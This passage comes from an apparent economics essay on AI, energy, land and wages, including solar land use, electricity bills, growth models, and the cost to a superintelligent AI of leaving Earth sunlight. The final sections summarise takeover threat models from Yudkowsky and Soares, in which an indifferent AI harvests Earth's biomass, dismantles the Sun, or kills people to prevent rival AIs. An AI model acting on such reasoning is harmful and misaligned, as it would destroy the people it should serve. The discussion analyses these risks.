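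- Solar panels in Texas average about a quarter of their maximum output, so running 1 megawatt of chips takes 4 megawatts of panels, or about 4 acres.
- Keeping the chips on 99.99 percent of the time, even in winter, takes two and a half times as many panels, or 10 acres, plus about a day's worth of batteries.
- One megawatt runs about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at roughly a kilowatt each.
- Each H100 does about as much computing as a human brain.

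That gives 1,000 brain-equivalents on 10 acres, or 100 per acre. (Handmer said 1,000 per acre in the interview, which is ten times what his own figures give.) The world has about 3.9 billion acres of cropland, a little under half an acre per person, so the cropland that feeds one person could support about 50 brain-equivalents of AI work.

The comparison between a chip and a brain is the least certain step. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several factors of ten, and a chip with the same computing power as a brain might not do the same work.

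| Assumption | Brain-equivalents on half an acre |
|---|---|
| Handmer's figures | 50 |
| Backup generators replace 60 percent of the panels | 125 |
| Chips become as efficient as a brain, at 20 watts | 2,500 |
| A brain is worth 100 H100s | 0.5 |

Even at the lowest figure, computing could earn more from the land than farming, depending on what the AI's work sells for. A $35,000 H100 used continuously for five years costs about 80 cents an hour. If each brain-equivalent needed one H100 and its work sold for $2 an hour, 50 of them would bring in $876,000 a year, and their chips would cost about $350,000. Half an acre of American maize brings in around $360. But if each brain-equivalent needed 100 H100s, its work would have to sell for about $80 an hour just to pay for the chips.

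The gap is much smaller if the landowner sells only electricity. An acre of maize yields about 180 bushels a year, worth $720 at $4 a bushel. An acre of panels in Handmer's tight layout produces about 2,190 megawatt-hours a year, worth $65,700 at $30 each, or about 90 times as much. Most American solar farms use at least five acres per megawatt, which cuts the ratio to below 20. These figures are revenue before costs, and the panels on Handmer's acre might cost a million dollars to install. Solar developers commonly offer American farmers around $1,000 an acre a year, while cropland rents for about $160 on average, so the ratio of rents is closer to six.

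The surplus from AI work goes mainly to whoever owns the scarcest input, currently chips, so landowners would not necessarily collect it. Handmer expects chips to remain the hardest part to make. Patel cites a forecast of 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide by 2028. Powering all of them with Handmer's solar farms would take about a million acres, an area equal to 1/3,900 of the world's cropland.

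Today's data centres need even less land because many run on gas. Figures in Masley's *Data center land use issues are fake* imply that a gas plant takes between 0.05 and 0.3 acres per megawatt, at most a thirtieth of what Handmer's solar farm needs. Masley, quoted in Willison (2026), adds that American farmers sold 77 times as much land between 2000 and 2024 as all data centres will occupy in 2028, and still grew more food than ever. He also describes a Virginia farmer who sold a few acres of mediocre hay field to a data-centre company for ten times their value as farmland. The sale didn't harm the food supply, but it illustrates how easily such a company can outbid a farm.

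If land did become scarce, AI companies could easily afford the higher price. Handmer and Patel estimate that the chips for a 5-gigawatt data centre cost $250 billion and its 50,000 acres cost a few hundred million dollars, or about 0.1 percent of the total. At $100,000 an acre, the land would still add only 2 percent. But the half acre of cropland that feeds one person would then be worth $50,000, and an owner who wanted a 5 percent return would need $2,500 a year from it. Food prices would have to cover that amount for each person, whether or not people's incomes had kept up.

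### Separate niches

Replying in *The Limits to AIs*, Ugo Bardi accepts that people risk being "paneled out", since solar panels and crops both need sunny land. His argument starts from a 1934 experiment in which the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in one flask with the same food, and one died out. Biologists concluded that two species cannot coexist indefinitely on the same limiting resource.

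But the rule applies only to species that share a niche. Trees overshadow grass wherever both can grow, yet grass covers the mountainsides above the treeline. Bardi expects a similar division between people and AI. Solar panels work best on flat, dry, sunny land, such as the Sahara, the Atacama and central Australia, where few people have ever lived. They do badly in monsoon regions, cloudy coastal areas, places above about 60 degrees of latitude, and wet tropical forests, where clouds cut their output by 40 to 60 percent. Bardi estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the world's ice-free land is poor for panels but decent for people.

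He acknowledges that AI could put panels on this land anyway. He thinks it would choose not to because panels and chips need limited minerals, so it would use them where they yield the most. That would eventually mean space, where a panel receives about seven times as much sunlight as at the best sites on Earth. Bardi puts the practical advantage at 10 to 15 times, although orbital data centres would still cost more than ground ones at today's launch prices. He thinks most AIs would leave and keep only some mines and solar farms on Earth.

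At 10 acres per megawatt, solar panels covering the Sahara alone could power about 230 terawatts of chips, over 4,000 times what the world's data centres draw now. Solar panels and farms can also share some land. Clamons points out that many crops grow better with some shade, and that panels can go on roofs and car parks. He expects people to compete over land, water and fertiliser rather than sunlight, since the world's plants and solar panels together use only about 0.5 percent of the sunlight absorbed at the surface.

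Bardi's treeline is a weaker limit than a real one, because a panel under clouds still produces some electricity, whereas a tree planted too high on a mountain dies. If clouds halved a panel's output, a company would need twice as many panels. Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, so doubling its cost would raise the total by at most about 23 percent. A company that could sell AI work for much more than it cost would still pay for cloudy land once the sunny land had run out. If data centres' electricity demand grew by 15 percent a year, their solar panels would fill the Sahara in 55 to 60 years, or in about 12 if demand doubled every year.

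The line would also run through places where people live. Egypt's Nile valley, the Punjab and California's Central Valley are flat, sunny and fairly dry, and irrigation has made them some of the world's most productive farmland. Bardi gives people the temperate and polar regions, but a large share of humanity lives elsewhere.

Minerals are the biggest weakness in Bardi's argument. It depends on their being scarce, and people need many of the same ones as AI, such as copper for wiring. He expects AI to mine whatever is left on Earth, leaving people to recycle the ruins of their own industry. People and AI would then have separate land but would still have competed for metals. Supplies from the Moon, Mars or the asteroids could prevent that, but Bardi says nobody yet knows how good those supplies are.

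### Data centres and household bills

Electricity already provides some evidence of whether AI can outbid people. In November 2026, the IEA projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under current policies, roughly double their 2025 use (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). The increase is less than 2 percent of the world's current electricity use, but data centres cluster together, and in Virginia they already use more than a fifth of the state's electricity.

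Companies that sell AI can afford much higher electricity prices than households can. In Handmer's example, a customer pays $100 a month for AI that uses 10 cents' worth of electricity. If electricity became 100 times more expensive, the company could raise the subscription to $110 and be no worse off. A pensioner who heats a house with electricity could not afford anything close to that increase.

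Data centres seem to have lowered household electricity prices in the United States until recently. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that they cut residential rates by about 6 percent between 2019 and 2024. Simply comparing states could mislead, because companies may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. The paper therefore bases its estimate on the length of highway that a 1947 federal plan assigned to each state. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow highways and attract data centres, and the 1947 planners could not have known about today's electricity prices. The 6 percent figure comes from a model fitted to data from 2015 onwards, and the same model fitted only to 2019–2024 implies a fall of about 3 percent.

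A new data centre can lower electricity prices because much of an electricity bill pays for fixed costs. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year, sells 10 terawatt-hours a year and spends 4 cents per kilowatt-hour on fuel. It has to charge 14 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover its costs. If a data centre buys another 2 terawatt-hours and fuel rises to 4.5 cents, the fixed costs are spread over more sales and the price falls to 12.8 cents. But if the utility also has to spend $400 million a year on new plants and power lines to serve the data centre, the price rises to 16.2 cents.

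The second case may be more common now. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse their result. Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don't raise rates* notes that their data end in 2024, when the grid still had spare capacity and the AI boom was just beginning. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, household electricity prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025. That timing fits a reversal but doesn't prove that data centres caused the price increase.

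*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what could happen in Texas by 2030. Companies have announced 371 data-centre projects there, totalling 38.9 gigawatts, on a grid where demand now ranges from 35 to 85 gigawatts. Without new power stations or lines, unmet demand would equal 9.5 to 13.4 percent of the electricity delivered. With the cheapest mix of new plants and lines, households would pay 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May to October, or about $16 more a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours.

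About two-thirds of this increase comes from wholesale prices and the rest from charges for new power lines. In a wholesale market, the most expensive plant needed at a given moment sets the price for everyone, so households pay more even for electricity from plants that were already running. Building a quarter of the announced projects would cause 60 percent of the wholesale increase. If companies could build gas plants next to the data centres, the total increase would drop to 0.92 cents. These figures are probably too high, because companies may never build all the announced projects.

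Actual increases of this kind are easier to find in measured local prices, and they are smaller. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *Don't Blame the Data Centers* describes a University of Southern California study of grid locations that got their first data centre. In the first year, congestion on the power lines added $2.30 per megawatt-hour to the local wholesale price, or 0.23 cents per kilowatt-hour.

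The clearest signs of households paying for AI's growth come from PJM, the largest electricity market in the United States, which serves 66 million people in and around the Mid-Atlantic. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that growing demand has generally not come with large price rises, but E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) names PJM as the exception. PJM uses auctions to pay power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres. Some of that money pays for demand that does not exist yet. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November the monitor and several states' consumer advocates asked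 PJM to postpone its December auction until it removed data centres from its forecast.

Data centres explain only part of PJM's higher costs. Total wholesale costs had risen by 46 percent to $56.7 billion by August 2026, and data centres accounted for 9 percent of that total, according to Howland (2026) in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*. Even if that 9 percent were entirely new, it would account for less than a third of the increase. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, blame PJM itself, and estimate that errors in its model of supply and demand will cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Both explanations can be true, because a badly designed auction does more damage when demand is rising quickly.

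Regulators can decide who pays for much of this. Some states now require data centres to sign long contracts or pay a minimum bill, so that households don't have to pay for a power plant built for a customer who never arrives. These rules work well for assigning the cost of new lines and plants but do less to limit wholesale prices, which rise for everyone when supply is tight.

### Memory chips

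AI companies also compete with phone and laptop makers for memory chips. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked chips that supply data very quickly. Manufacturers can make it with much of the same factory capacity they use for the ordinary memory in phones and laptops, so making more of it leaves less capacity for ordinary memory. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027.

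Manufacturers were reluctant to expand at first. Patel recalls SK Hynix and Samsung worrying that the extra capacity would be wasted if AI demand did not last.

Suppose a memory shortage adds $40 to the cost of a phone. That is 5 percent of the price of an $800 phone but more than a quarter of the price of a $150 one, so someone who can only afford the cheaper phone is more likely to go without.

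More energy would do little for that buyer, because electricity is only a small part of the price of a memory chip. New factories would help more. Memory is reproducible in Korinek and Suh's sense, so high prices should eventually bring more supply, but a factory takes years to build and AI companies can bid for its output too.

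## Whether trade and wages would keep people supplied

People who own no land or shares can still buy food and electricity if they earn enough from work. The main reason to expect that they would, even if AI did every job better, is comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if they give up less of other goods to make it than anyone else would. They can have this advantage even if they are worse at making everything.

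### What comparative advantage guarantees

Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 pages of software or bake 20 loaves, while a person can write one page or bake one loaf. The AI is better at both, but each loaf it bakes means five pages unwritten, and each loaf the person bakes means only one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in bread. If they trade at three pages a loaf, both sides gain:

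- The person bakes eight loaves in a day, keeps four and sells four for 12 pages. Working alone, a person who baked four loaves would have time to write only four pages.
- The AI's owner gets four loaves for 12 pages. Having the AI bake them would have meant giving up 20.

The economist David Ricardo published the principle of comparative advantage in 1817. It guarantees that both sides can gain from trade at some price, but it sets no minimum on what the weaker side earns.

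The example also leaves out land. Suppose the wheat for one loaf takes a plot that the AI's owner would pay 100 pages to cover with solar panels. The person still has a comparative advantage in baking, but nobody will pay a baker more than five pages an hour, because above that price it is cheaper to have the AI bake. A loaf then costs up to 105 pages, and a baker who earns 40 pages in an eight-hour day can buy less than four-tenths of a loaf.

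Yudkowsky makes the same objection, that the usual arithmetic assumes everyone's labour continues to exist whatever they earn. Comparative advantage already fails to feed everyone. Every adult in Africa has a comparative advantage in something, yet around a fifth of the continent's people are undernourished.

### Smith's case for well-paid work

Noah Smith thinks most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI did everything better. He published the argument as *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in March 2024 and reposted it in 2026 with a clarification. It rests on the fact that AI needs computing power, or compute, which is limited at any moment, while human brains and muscles use none.

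Smith's example is an hour-long medical appointment. A certain amount of compute could provide an appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor could provide one worth $200. But the same compute could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. That $2,000 is the opportunity cost of using the AI as a doctor. A clinic would have to pay at least that much for a $1,000 appointment, so it would hire the human instead. Smith adds that a society made rich by AI could pay the human very well.

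The human doctor's job depends on compute staying scarce. Suppose the supply grows until the compute needed for one AI appointment is worth only $900 in its best alternative use. The clinic can then buy that compute for $900 and provide an appointment worth $1,000, which leaves the patient $100 better off. The human doctor's appointment is worth $200, so the doctor can charge at most $100 to leave the patient equally well off. If the value of the alternative use falls to $800, the human doctor can charge nothing.

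Smith denies that abundance could have this effect. He argues that more AI makes society richer and that the extra spending raises the value of AI's best uses, so the opportunity cost keeps rising no matter how much compute there is.

Compute is still fairly scarce. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million of the most capable AI agents at once. Even working all 168 hours of the week, those agents would supply only 4 to 20 percent as many hours as the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers would at 40 hours each. But the same chips could run billions of agents based on more efficient open models, and Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, AI work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $6 in two years.

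Smith acknowledges that energy is the weak point in the argument, because people and AI both need it. If companies could make more compute just by using more energy, he writes, it could make economic sense to starve people to run more AI. He doubted in 2024 that this would happen, partly because chip factories are hard to build. Their cost doubles every four years, a pattern known as Rock's Law.

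In the 2026 clarification, Smith names two limits that could protect wages, a shortage of compute and restrictions on the energy and land that data centres may use. He now describes the post as an argument for some restriction of this kind, though not necessarily the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants.

If a shortage of power limits the number of AIs, abundant energy lets their owners run more of them, which lowers the opportunity cost that protects human wages. A legal cap could limit the number instead, but governments would have to enforce it when plentiful energy made it hardest to justify. A cap on grid electricity would also miss data centres in orbit, which wouldn't draw on Earth's power supply but would run AI that competes for the same jobs.

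### Chip factories and horses

The blogger Steve Newman's reply to Smith, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, gives several reasons why employers might not hire people even at low wages. An AI might finish a job in less time than it takes to explain the job to a person. Jobs might change faster than people can retrain. People might also waste valuable materials, as a human surgeon would if an AI had a higher success rate.

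The last of these can push the value of a person's work below zero. If a worker adds $40 an hour but spoils $50 more in materials than an AI would, the employer loses money even if the worker works for free. Cheap materials would weaken this objection, but not in jobs where mistakes can harm a patient.

In an email exchange he published as *Conversation with Noah Smith*, Newman asked why a ruler who cared only about wealth would feed and house people instead of using those resources to build more chip factories. Farmland could hold solar panels, and the materials used to maintain houses could go into robots. A shortage of compute creates work for people in the short term, but it also encourages investors to expand the supply.

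Smith agreed that the argument from comparative advantage depends on a limit to how much compute anyone can build, and said that technology would determine whether such a limit lasted. If it didn't last, governments could limit data centres' electricity, which he called "the one simple super-regulation" needed. Newman and Smith eventually agreed that people would have plenty of work if either nature or law limited AI, and that redistributing wealth could support them if neither did. Newman expects no serious natural limit.

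Critics of Smith often bring up horses. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but after the motor car arrived, their owners sent many of them to slaughter. Europe has about 90 percent fewer horses than in 1890. Smith explains that horses needed stables on urban land and people's time to look after them, and both had become more valuable in other uses. Horses were displaced even though feed, their source of energy, was becoming cheaper and more abundant.

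The economist Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives three reasons why people should do better than horses did. One is that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, while AI is not a perfect substitute for people. Two kinds of worker are perfect substitutes only if one can replace the other at the same rate in every job. An AI that does the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists is therefore not a perfect substitute, and people can specialise where its lead is smallest. Even graduates and non-graduates are far from perfect substitutes.

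Tabarrok also argues that investment and technology will make people more productive. Adding many AI workers would raise the return on factories and tools, so investors would build more of them, giving people more to work with. People can also use technology that horses could not, as a farmer does when driving a tractor. Finally, people own the AI and will spend some of the proceeds on things that other people make, whereas horses had no money to buy one another's work.

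He concedes that being more productive doesn't guarantee a higher wage, because the price of what people make could fall faster than their output rises. His worst case is fairly expensive robots with roughly human intelligence, which would take many jobs without adding much to growth. He thinks this is unlikely. But his argument depends on people and machines staying different, and people's advantage in physical work shrinks as robots improve.

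### What the growth models find

In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Philip Trammell identifies two assumptions on which much of this dispute depends: how well machines can substitute for people, and whether natural resources limit production. The table applies three of his formulas to an economy with one unit of labour (L), where capital (K), meaning machines of every kind, grows from 100 units to 10,000.

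| Assumption | Output | Change in output | Change in the wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and machines still complement each other a little | (√K + √L)² | 84 times higher | 9 times higher |
| Machines are perfect substitutes for people | K + L | 99 times higher | none |
| Perfect substitutes, and scarce resources hold back production | √(K + L) | 10 times higher | falls by 90 percent |

In all three cases, workers' share of output falls. A low share alone doesn't make them poor, because a small share of a very large economy can still be a lot.

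Trammell notes that payments for natural resources are a small part of today's economy, so their scarcity should not reduce wages much at first. He also shows that wages can fall even without scarcity. In his model, some machines help people work and others work alone. If the machines that work alone become ten times as productive, investors move their money into them, and people are left with fewer tools. In the version where labour and tools contribute equally to the work people do, the wage falls to a tenth of its previous level.

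Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies an economy in which machines can replace people in everything. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic. The model assumes the following:

- A finite amount of compute is enough to do any job, including physical and social work.
- The supply of compute grows without limit.
- Doubling both compute and labour doubles output, so nothing else is scarce.
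- Markets are competitive, and workers earn what they add to output.

AI eventually does all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and food. People may keep some other work, such as crafts and hospitality. A person's wage settles at or below the value of the compute needed to replace them. In the bread example, the AI bakes 20 loaves an hour, so each loaf a human bakes saves the AI three minutes and earns the baker at most what three minutes of the AI's time is worth.

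In Restrepo's model, the value of AI's time settles at a constant, whereas Smith expects it to keep rising. Output grows in line with compute while wages stop growing, so workers' share of output approaches zero. Restrepo cites an estimate that civilisation could eventually perform 10⁵⁴ calculations per second, compared with 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one brain. On those figures, eight billion people would earn less than one part in 10²⁶ of all income.

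Restrepo also proves that, in this model, workers' total wages would be at least as high as before AI. In the proof, some workers move to a zone without AI and produce as they used to. They would earn their old wages there, so employers outside must pay at least as much to keep them. This holds for workers as a group, and some individuals could still earn less than before.

But workers in an AI-free zone would have to outbid the AI economy for the land and energy they need. Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails if such resources are scarce. He expects the damage to be limited, because AI would help expand the supply and because the total of wages and land income would still rise. However, that total could rise even if wages fell, which would leave workers who own no land worse off.

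Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) think the gains to workers are much less certain. In *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's paper, they point out that he compares full automation with an economy that has no automation, so the result doesn't show that workers would be better off than they are today.

In some models, people have a permanent role. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) finds that human work would survive unlimited compute if there were at least one essential physical task that machines could never do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will have to keep checking what AI does, because unverified work could look valuable while damaging the economy. Both conclusions depend on AI being unable to do something important, so they don't apply to an AI that can do everything, including reliably check other AIs.

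Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* models how wages change as the economy approaches full automation. It assumes that machines take over tasks in order of how much compute they require, starting with the least. Wages rise at first, because people concentrate on the remaining tasks and have more machines to help them. Wages fall near full automation because too many people are left for the remaining tasks. In one illustration with ten times as much capital as labour, wages grow until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent.

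In Korinek and Suh's simulation of full automation within 20 years, output ends up growing 18 percent a year, but wages collapse before the last task is automated. Wages could keep rising forever if there were always enough tasks that only people could do, or if society reserved jobs such as priest and judge for people. But when they add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, even an endless supply of human-only tasks no longer prevents the collapse. Trammell accepts that wages would stop growing under Korinek and Suh's main assumptions, but calls the level at which wages settle arbitrary because it depends on a mathematical choice with no particular justification.

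In the nearer term, office workers may be the most exposed. In the most extreme of Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, AI makes output 32 percent higher by 2030 but leaves wages for cognitive work 11.5 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. Wages in other occupations grow faster than they would without AI.

Matthew Barnett makes the most pessimistic of these forecasts in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Barnett puts the chance that wages fall too low to live on at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are personal guesses rather than results from a model.

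Barnett expects technology to support wages for a time, but not indefinitely. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so progress has to slow eventually. Scarce land and energy would then largely determine wages, as they did before the Industrial Revolution. At that time, when wages fell below subsistence, people died, labour became scarcer, and wages recovered. With AI, the number of workers would not fall when people could no longer afford to eat, so wages could keep falling until they no longer covered the cost of running an AI.

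### A case in which output soars and the wage buys less food

Korinek and Suh's formulas show how a much richer economy could pay people less. Suppose machines can do everything, technology stays the same, and landowners receive 10 percent of all income:

output = A × (K + L)^0.9 × M^0.1

wage = 0.9 × A × (K + L)^−0.1 × M^0.1

Here A is the level of technology, K is machines, L is people and M is land. If machines multiply until K + L is 1,000 times larger, output rises by a factor of 1,000^0.9, or about 500. The wage falls to 1,000^−0.1, or about half, of its earlier level. The rent on each acre also rises about 500-fold.

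The halved wage measures what people can buy in general. Food takes more land than most goods, so it becomes relatively more expensive. Suppose land accounts for 20 percent of the cost of food, roughly the ratio of rent to revenue for American maize. How much food the wage buys then depends on whether farmers can grow the same food on less land by using more machines.

| | Before | After, if machines can replace land | After, if they cannot |
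|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Price of food | 1 | 2 | 101 |
| Food that the wage buys | 1 | 0.25 | 0.005 |

A worker whose daily wage used to buy 40 loaves can now buy ten with it in the better case, and needs five days' wages to buy one in the worse case. Reality would probably be closer to the better case, since farmers already use machines and fertiliser to get more from each acre.

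Better farming could make up the difference. In the better case, food production would have to become four times as efficient. American maize yields have risen about sevenfold since the 1930s, although extra fertiliser and machinery account for part of that.

Abundant energy could help too. If the supply of the scarce resource also grew 1,000-fold, output would rise 1,000-fold and the wage would not fall. Collectors in space cannot create farmland, but with enough electricity, growers could raise crops under lamps in stacked trays. If 2 percent of the electricity ended up as food energy, feeding one person would take about 5 kilowatts, nearly twice the average person's total energy use today. An economy with abundant energy could easily supply that, provided that people could pay for it.

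Abundant energy affects wages in two opposite ways. It makes goods less scarce, so a wage buys more, but it also allows more AI, which removes the scarcity of compute that Smith's argument depends on. If farmland or another resource stays scarce while AI multiplies, wages can still fall below the cost of the food a person needs.

### Income that does not come from work

People could be well supplied even if their work were worth nothing. In the worked case, rent makes up 10 percent of an economy that is 500 times larger. Divided equally, that rent would give each person 50 times the average income before the boom. If machines could replace land in farming, each share would buy 25 times as much food as a whole average income did before the boom. If they could not, it would buy half as much food as that income did, which is still more than the average person eats.

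In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse but most people to become vastly better off, because people also have other income, such as from investments. They wrote it for Mechanize, which works on automating labour, so they have a commercial interest in the prediction. Trammell is less sure that wages will fall, but he also expects most people to live eventually on investments or redistribution. He suggests that full automation could even make governments more generous, because taxing robots wouldn't reduce how much they work.

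Investments would help only people who have enough of them. Savings of $10,000 that grew by 18 percent a year, the rate of growth in Korinek and Suh's simulation, would be worth about $274,000 after 20 years. But someone with no wage who withdrew $5,000 a year from the same savings would run out in the third year. The poorest half of the world's adults own only about 2 percent of household wealth, so most of them would need public transfers or a share of some common property.

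Smith suggests public ownership of natural resources, with a fund that pays the proceeds to everyone. Alaska already does this with part of its oil revenue, usually paying each resident $1,000 to $2,000 a year. Smith thinks public ownership of resources would be easier than collective ownership of AI and would have the same result in the long run. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource in the same way. Governments would also need new taxes to pay for other transfers. In a talk, *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek observed that the whole tax system assumes that people earn income from work.

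These incomes could keep people supplied however low wages fell, but only while others honour the claims behind them. Landowners need courts to enforce their titles, and pensioners need a government that keeps paying. Barnett is optimistic overall but warns that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution when they could no longer earn a living by working. Smith worries that AI might come to own itself, in which case its profits would no longer go to people.

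## What it would cost to leave Earth its sunlight

An AI that could enclose the Sun in collectors, and that no court or army could stop, would not have to honour anyone's claim to wages, rent or a pension. The argument from abundant energy is that people would still be safe, because the AI would give up almost nothing by leaving Earth its sunlight.

Yudkowsky published the best-known reply in 2024. Earth receives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so an AI collecting the Sun's energy would give up that fraction of it by leaving a gap for Earth. The French businessman Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion at the time, and the same fraction of his fortune is about $77. He could easily spare that much, but he won't send it to a stranger who asks. Yudkowsky expects an AI with no interest in people to treat Earth's sunlight the same way. People couldn't buy the light either, unless they used it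 to make something that the AI couldn't get elsewhere with fewer resources.

Yudkowsky is arguing only against the claim, made by some people who want faster AI development, that superintelligent AIs will leave humanity alone simply because the solar system is large, even if nobody has managed to make them care about people. He answers that an AI with less energy does slightly worse at all its goals, so it needs some reason to accept the loss, and the size of the Sun is not a reason.

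The AI might still have another kind of reason to leave Earth its sunlight. Yudkowsky writes that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, and that whether he wants to matters far more than how rich he is. He adds that if developers could make an AI care about people, the Sun wouldn't need to be large. Eight billion human bodies run on 800 gigawatts, a tiny part of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

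The analogy is unfair in one respect, because Arnault would be giving a stranger something new, whereas the AI would be taking light that Earth already has. Many people who would never give a stranger $77 would never steal it either. But this difference protects humans only if the AI objects to taking things from others or fears the consequences.

### The price of a gap

The sparing cost is the share of its resources a powerful AI would give up by leaving people what they need to live. It varies enormously with the design.

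Yudkowsky's figure is right for collectors beyond Earth's orbit, which would lose only the light that Earth blocks. Collectors closer to the Sun would have to leave a much larger gap, because Earth receives light from the whole face of the Sun, which is 109 times as wide as Earth. At Mercury's distance, where Armstrong and Sandberg put their swarm, the gap would have to be about 860,000 km across, or 67 times Earth's width. If the AI sized the gap as though the Sun were a point, Earth would get about 1/30,000 of its present light.

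The gap would also have to follow Earth. Collectors at Mercury's distance circle the Sun in 88 days and Earth takes a year, so different collectors would constantly have to get out of the way. A simpler design keeps a fixed ring open to sunlight in the plane of Earth's orbit. Every orbit around the Sun crosses that plane twice, so the collectors could not avoid the ring, but they could turn edge-on as they passed through it.

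| What the AI leaves | Share of the Sun's output | Share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Energy for eight billion human bodies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.035 cents |
| Power to grow everyone's food under lamps | 1 × 10⁻¹³ | 2 cents |
| The light that Earth catches, and no more | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| A moving gap at Mercury's distance | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | $2.3 million |
| A fixed ring just inside Earth's orbit | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | $7 million |
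| A fixed ring at Mercury's distance | 7.4 × 10⁻³ | $1.3 billion |

The AI could lower the last three prices back towards $77 by putting more collectors beyond Earth's orbit to catch the light that passed through the gap but missed the planet. The first two options are even cheaper, but they would keep people alive in shelters while the forests died and the seas froze.

A gap in the swarm would not be enough to keep Earth habitable, because the swarm would also give off heat. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would eventually radiate about as much energy as it absorbed, so infrared radiation would reach Earth about as strongly as sunlight does now. With sunlight coming through the gap as well, Earth could absorb up to 340 watts per square metre on top of the usual 238. By the formula for waste heat, the surface would settle at around 360 K (87 °C). The AI would also have to point its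 radiators away from Earth or put up a heat shield.

People might not notice the danger until late. In the simplified version of the Mercury plan, collectors cover only 0.3 percent of the sky around the Sun after 25 years, but all of it after 30.

### The Sun as a store of matter

These estimates assume that the AI wants the Sun's light, but it might want the Sun's matter. The Sun contains more than 99.8 percent of the mass in the solar system, most of it hydrogen, and its gravity determines how fast it burns this fuel. An AI with plans for the next trillion years might prefer to take the Sun apart, build things with some of the matter and burn the rest slowly in its own reactors.

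Pulling the Sun apart against its own gravity takes as much energy as it gives off in tens of millions of years, so an AI could not do it quickly on sunlight alone. But fusing one kilogram of hydrogen releases enough energy to lift more than 3,000 kilograms off the Sun's surface, so an AI with large fusion reactors might be able to do it faster.

For such an AI, leaving Earth its natural sunlight would mean leaving the whole star alone. In the analogy, the price would rise from $77 to the entire $170 billion for as long as people needed the light.

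Lighting Earth with lamps would take far fewer resources than leaving it natural sunlight. Over five billion years, roughly the Sun's remaining lifetime, Earth would receive about 2.7 × 10³⁴ joules of sunlight. Fusing hydrogen releases about 6.4 × 10¹⁴ joules per kilogram. If a third of that became light, replacing the sunlight would take 1.3 × 10²⁰ kg of hydrogen, or 6 × 10⁻¹¹ of the Sun's mass. The same fraction of Arnault's fortune would be about $11. Earth could stay in roughly its present orbit if the AI kept the rest of the Sun's matter spread evenly inside that orbit.

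But an AI would have to build these lamps and maintain them for billions of years, whereas it could spare people just by leaving the Sun alone. An AI that was indifferent to people would not build the lamps.

### Why an AI might use Earth first

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, who with Benson-Tilsen developed the model of an indifferent agent, gives several reasons why such an AI would not leave Earth alone. People often ask why it wouldn't mine asteroids instead. Soares answers that it could mine asteroids and also harvest Earth's living things for energy, as long as they yielded more energy than it took to harvest them.

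Soares and Benson-Tilsen estimated that the living matter on a square metre of land holds 10⁸ joules, which comes to about 1.5 × 10²² joules across all of Earth's land. This equals 23 years of the world's present energy use, but the Sun gives off as much in 40 microseconds. Living matter would therefore be valuable fuel only to an AI that was just starting out. Soares thinks this early boost could speed up everything the AI did afterwards, including launching probes to other galaxies.

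His second reason is security. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them forever. Carl Shulman disagrees in the comments, saying several AI police officers per person would use little energy compared with what the human body needs. If each officer ran on 20 watts, like a brain, five of them would use the same 100 watts as the person they guarded. Even ten Nvidia H100 chips per person would take 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output, or about 2.5 cents in the analogy.

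Soares also expects an AI to stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into better trading partners. He grants that horses survived the car partly because people like having them around, and that an AI that liked people in the same way would not kill them. His post is about an AI that doesn't care about people at all, and he repeatedly told commenters that he was not trying to prove in that post that AIs would be like this.

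### What a delay would cost

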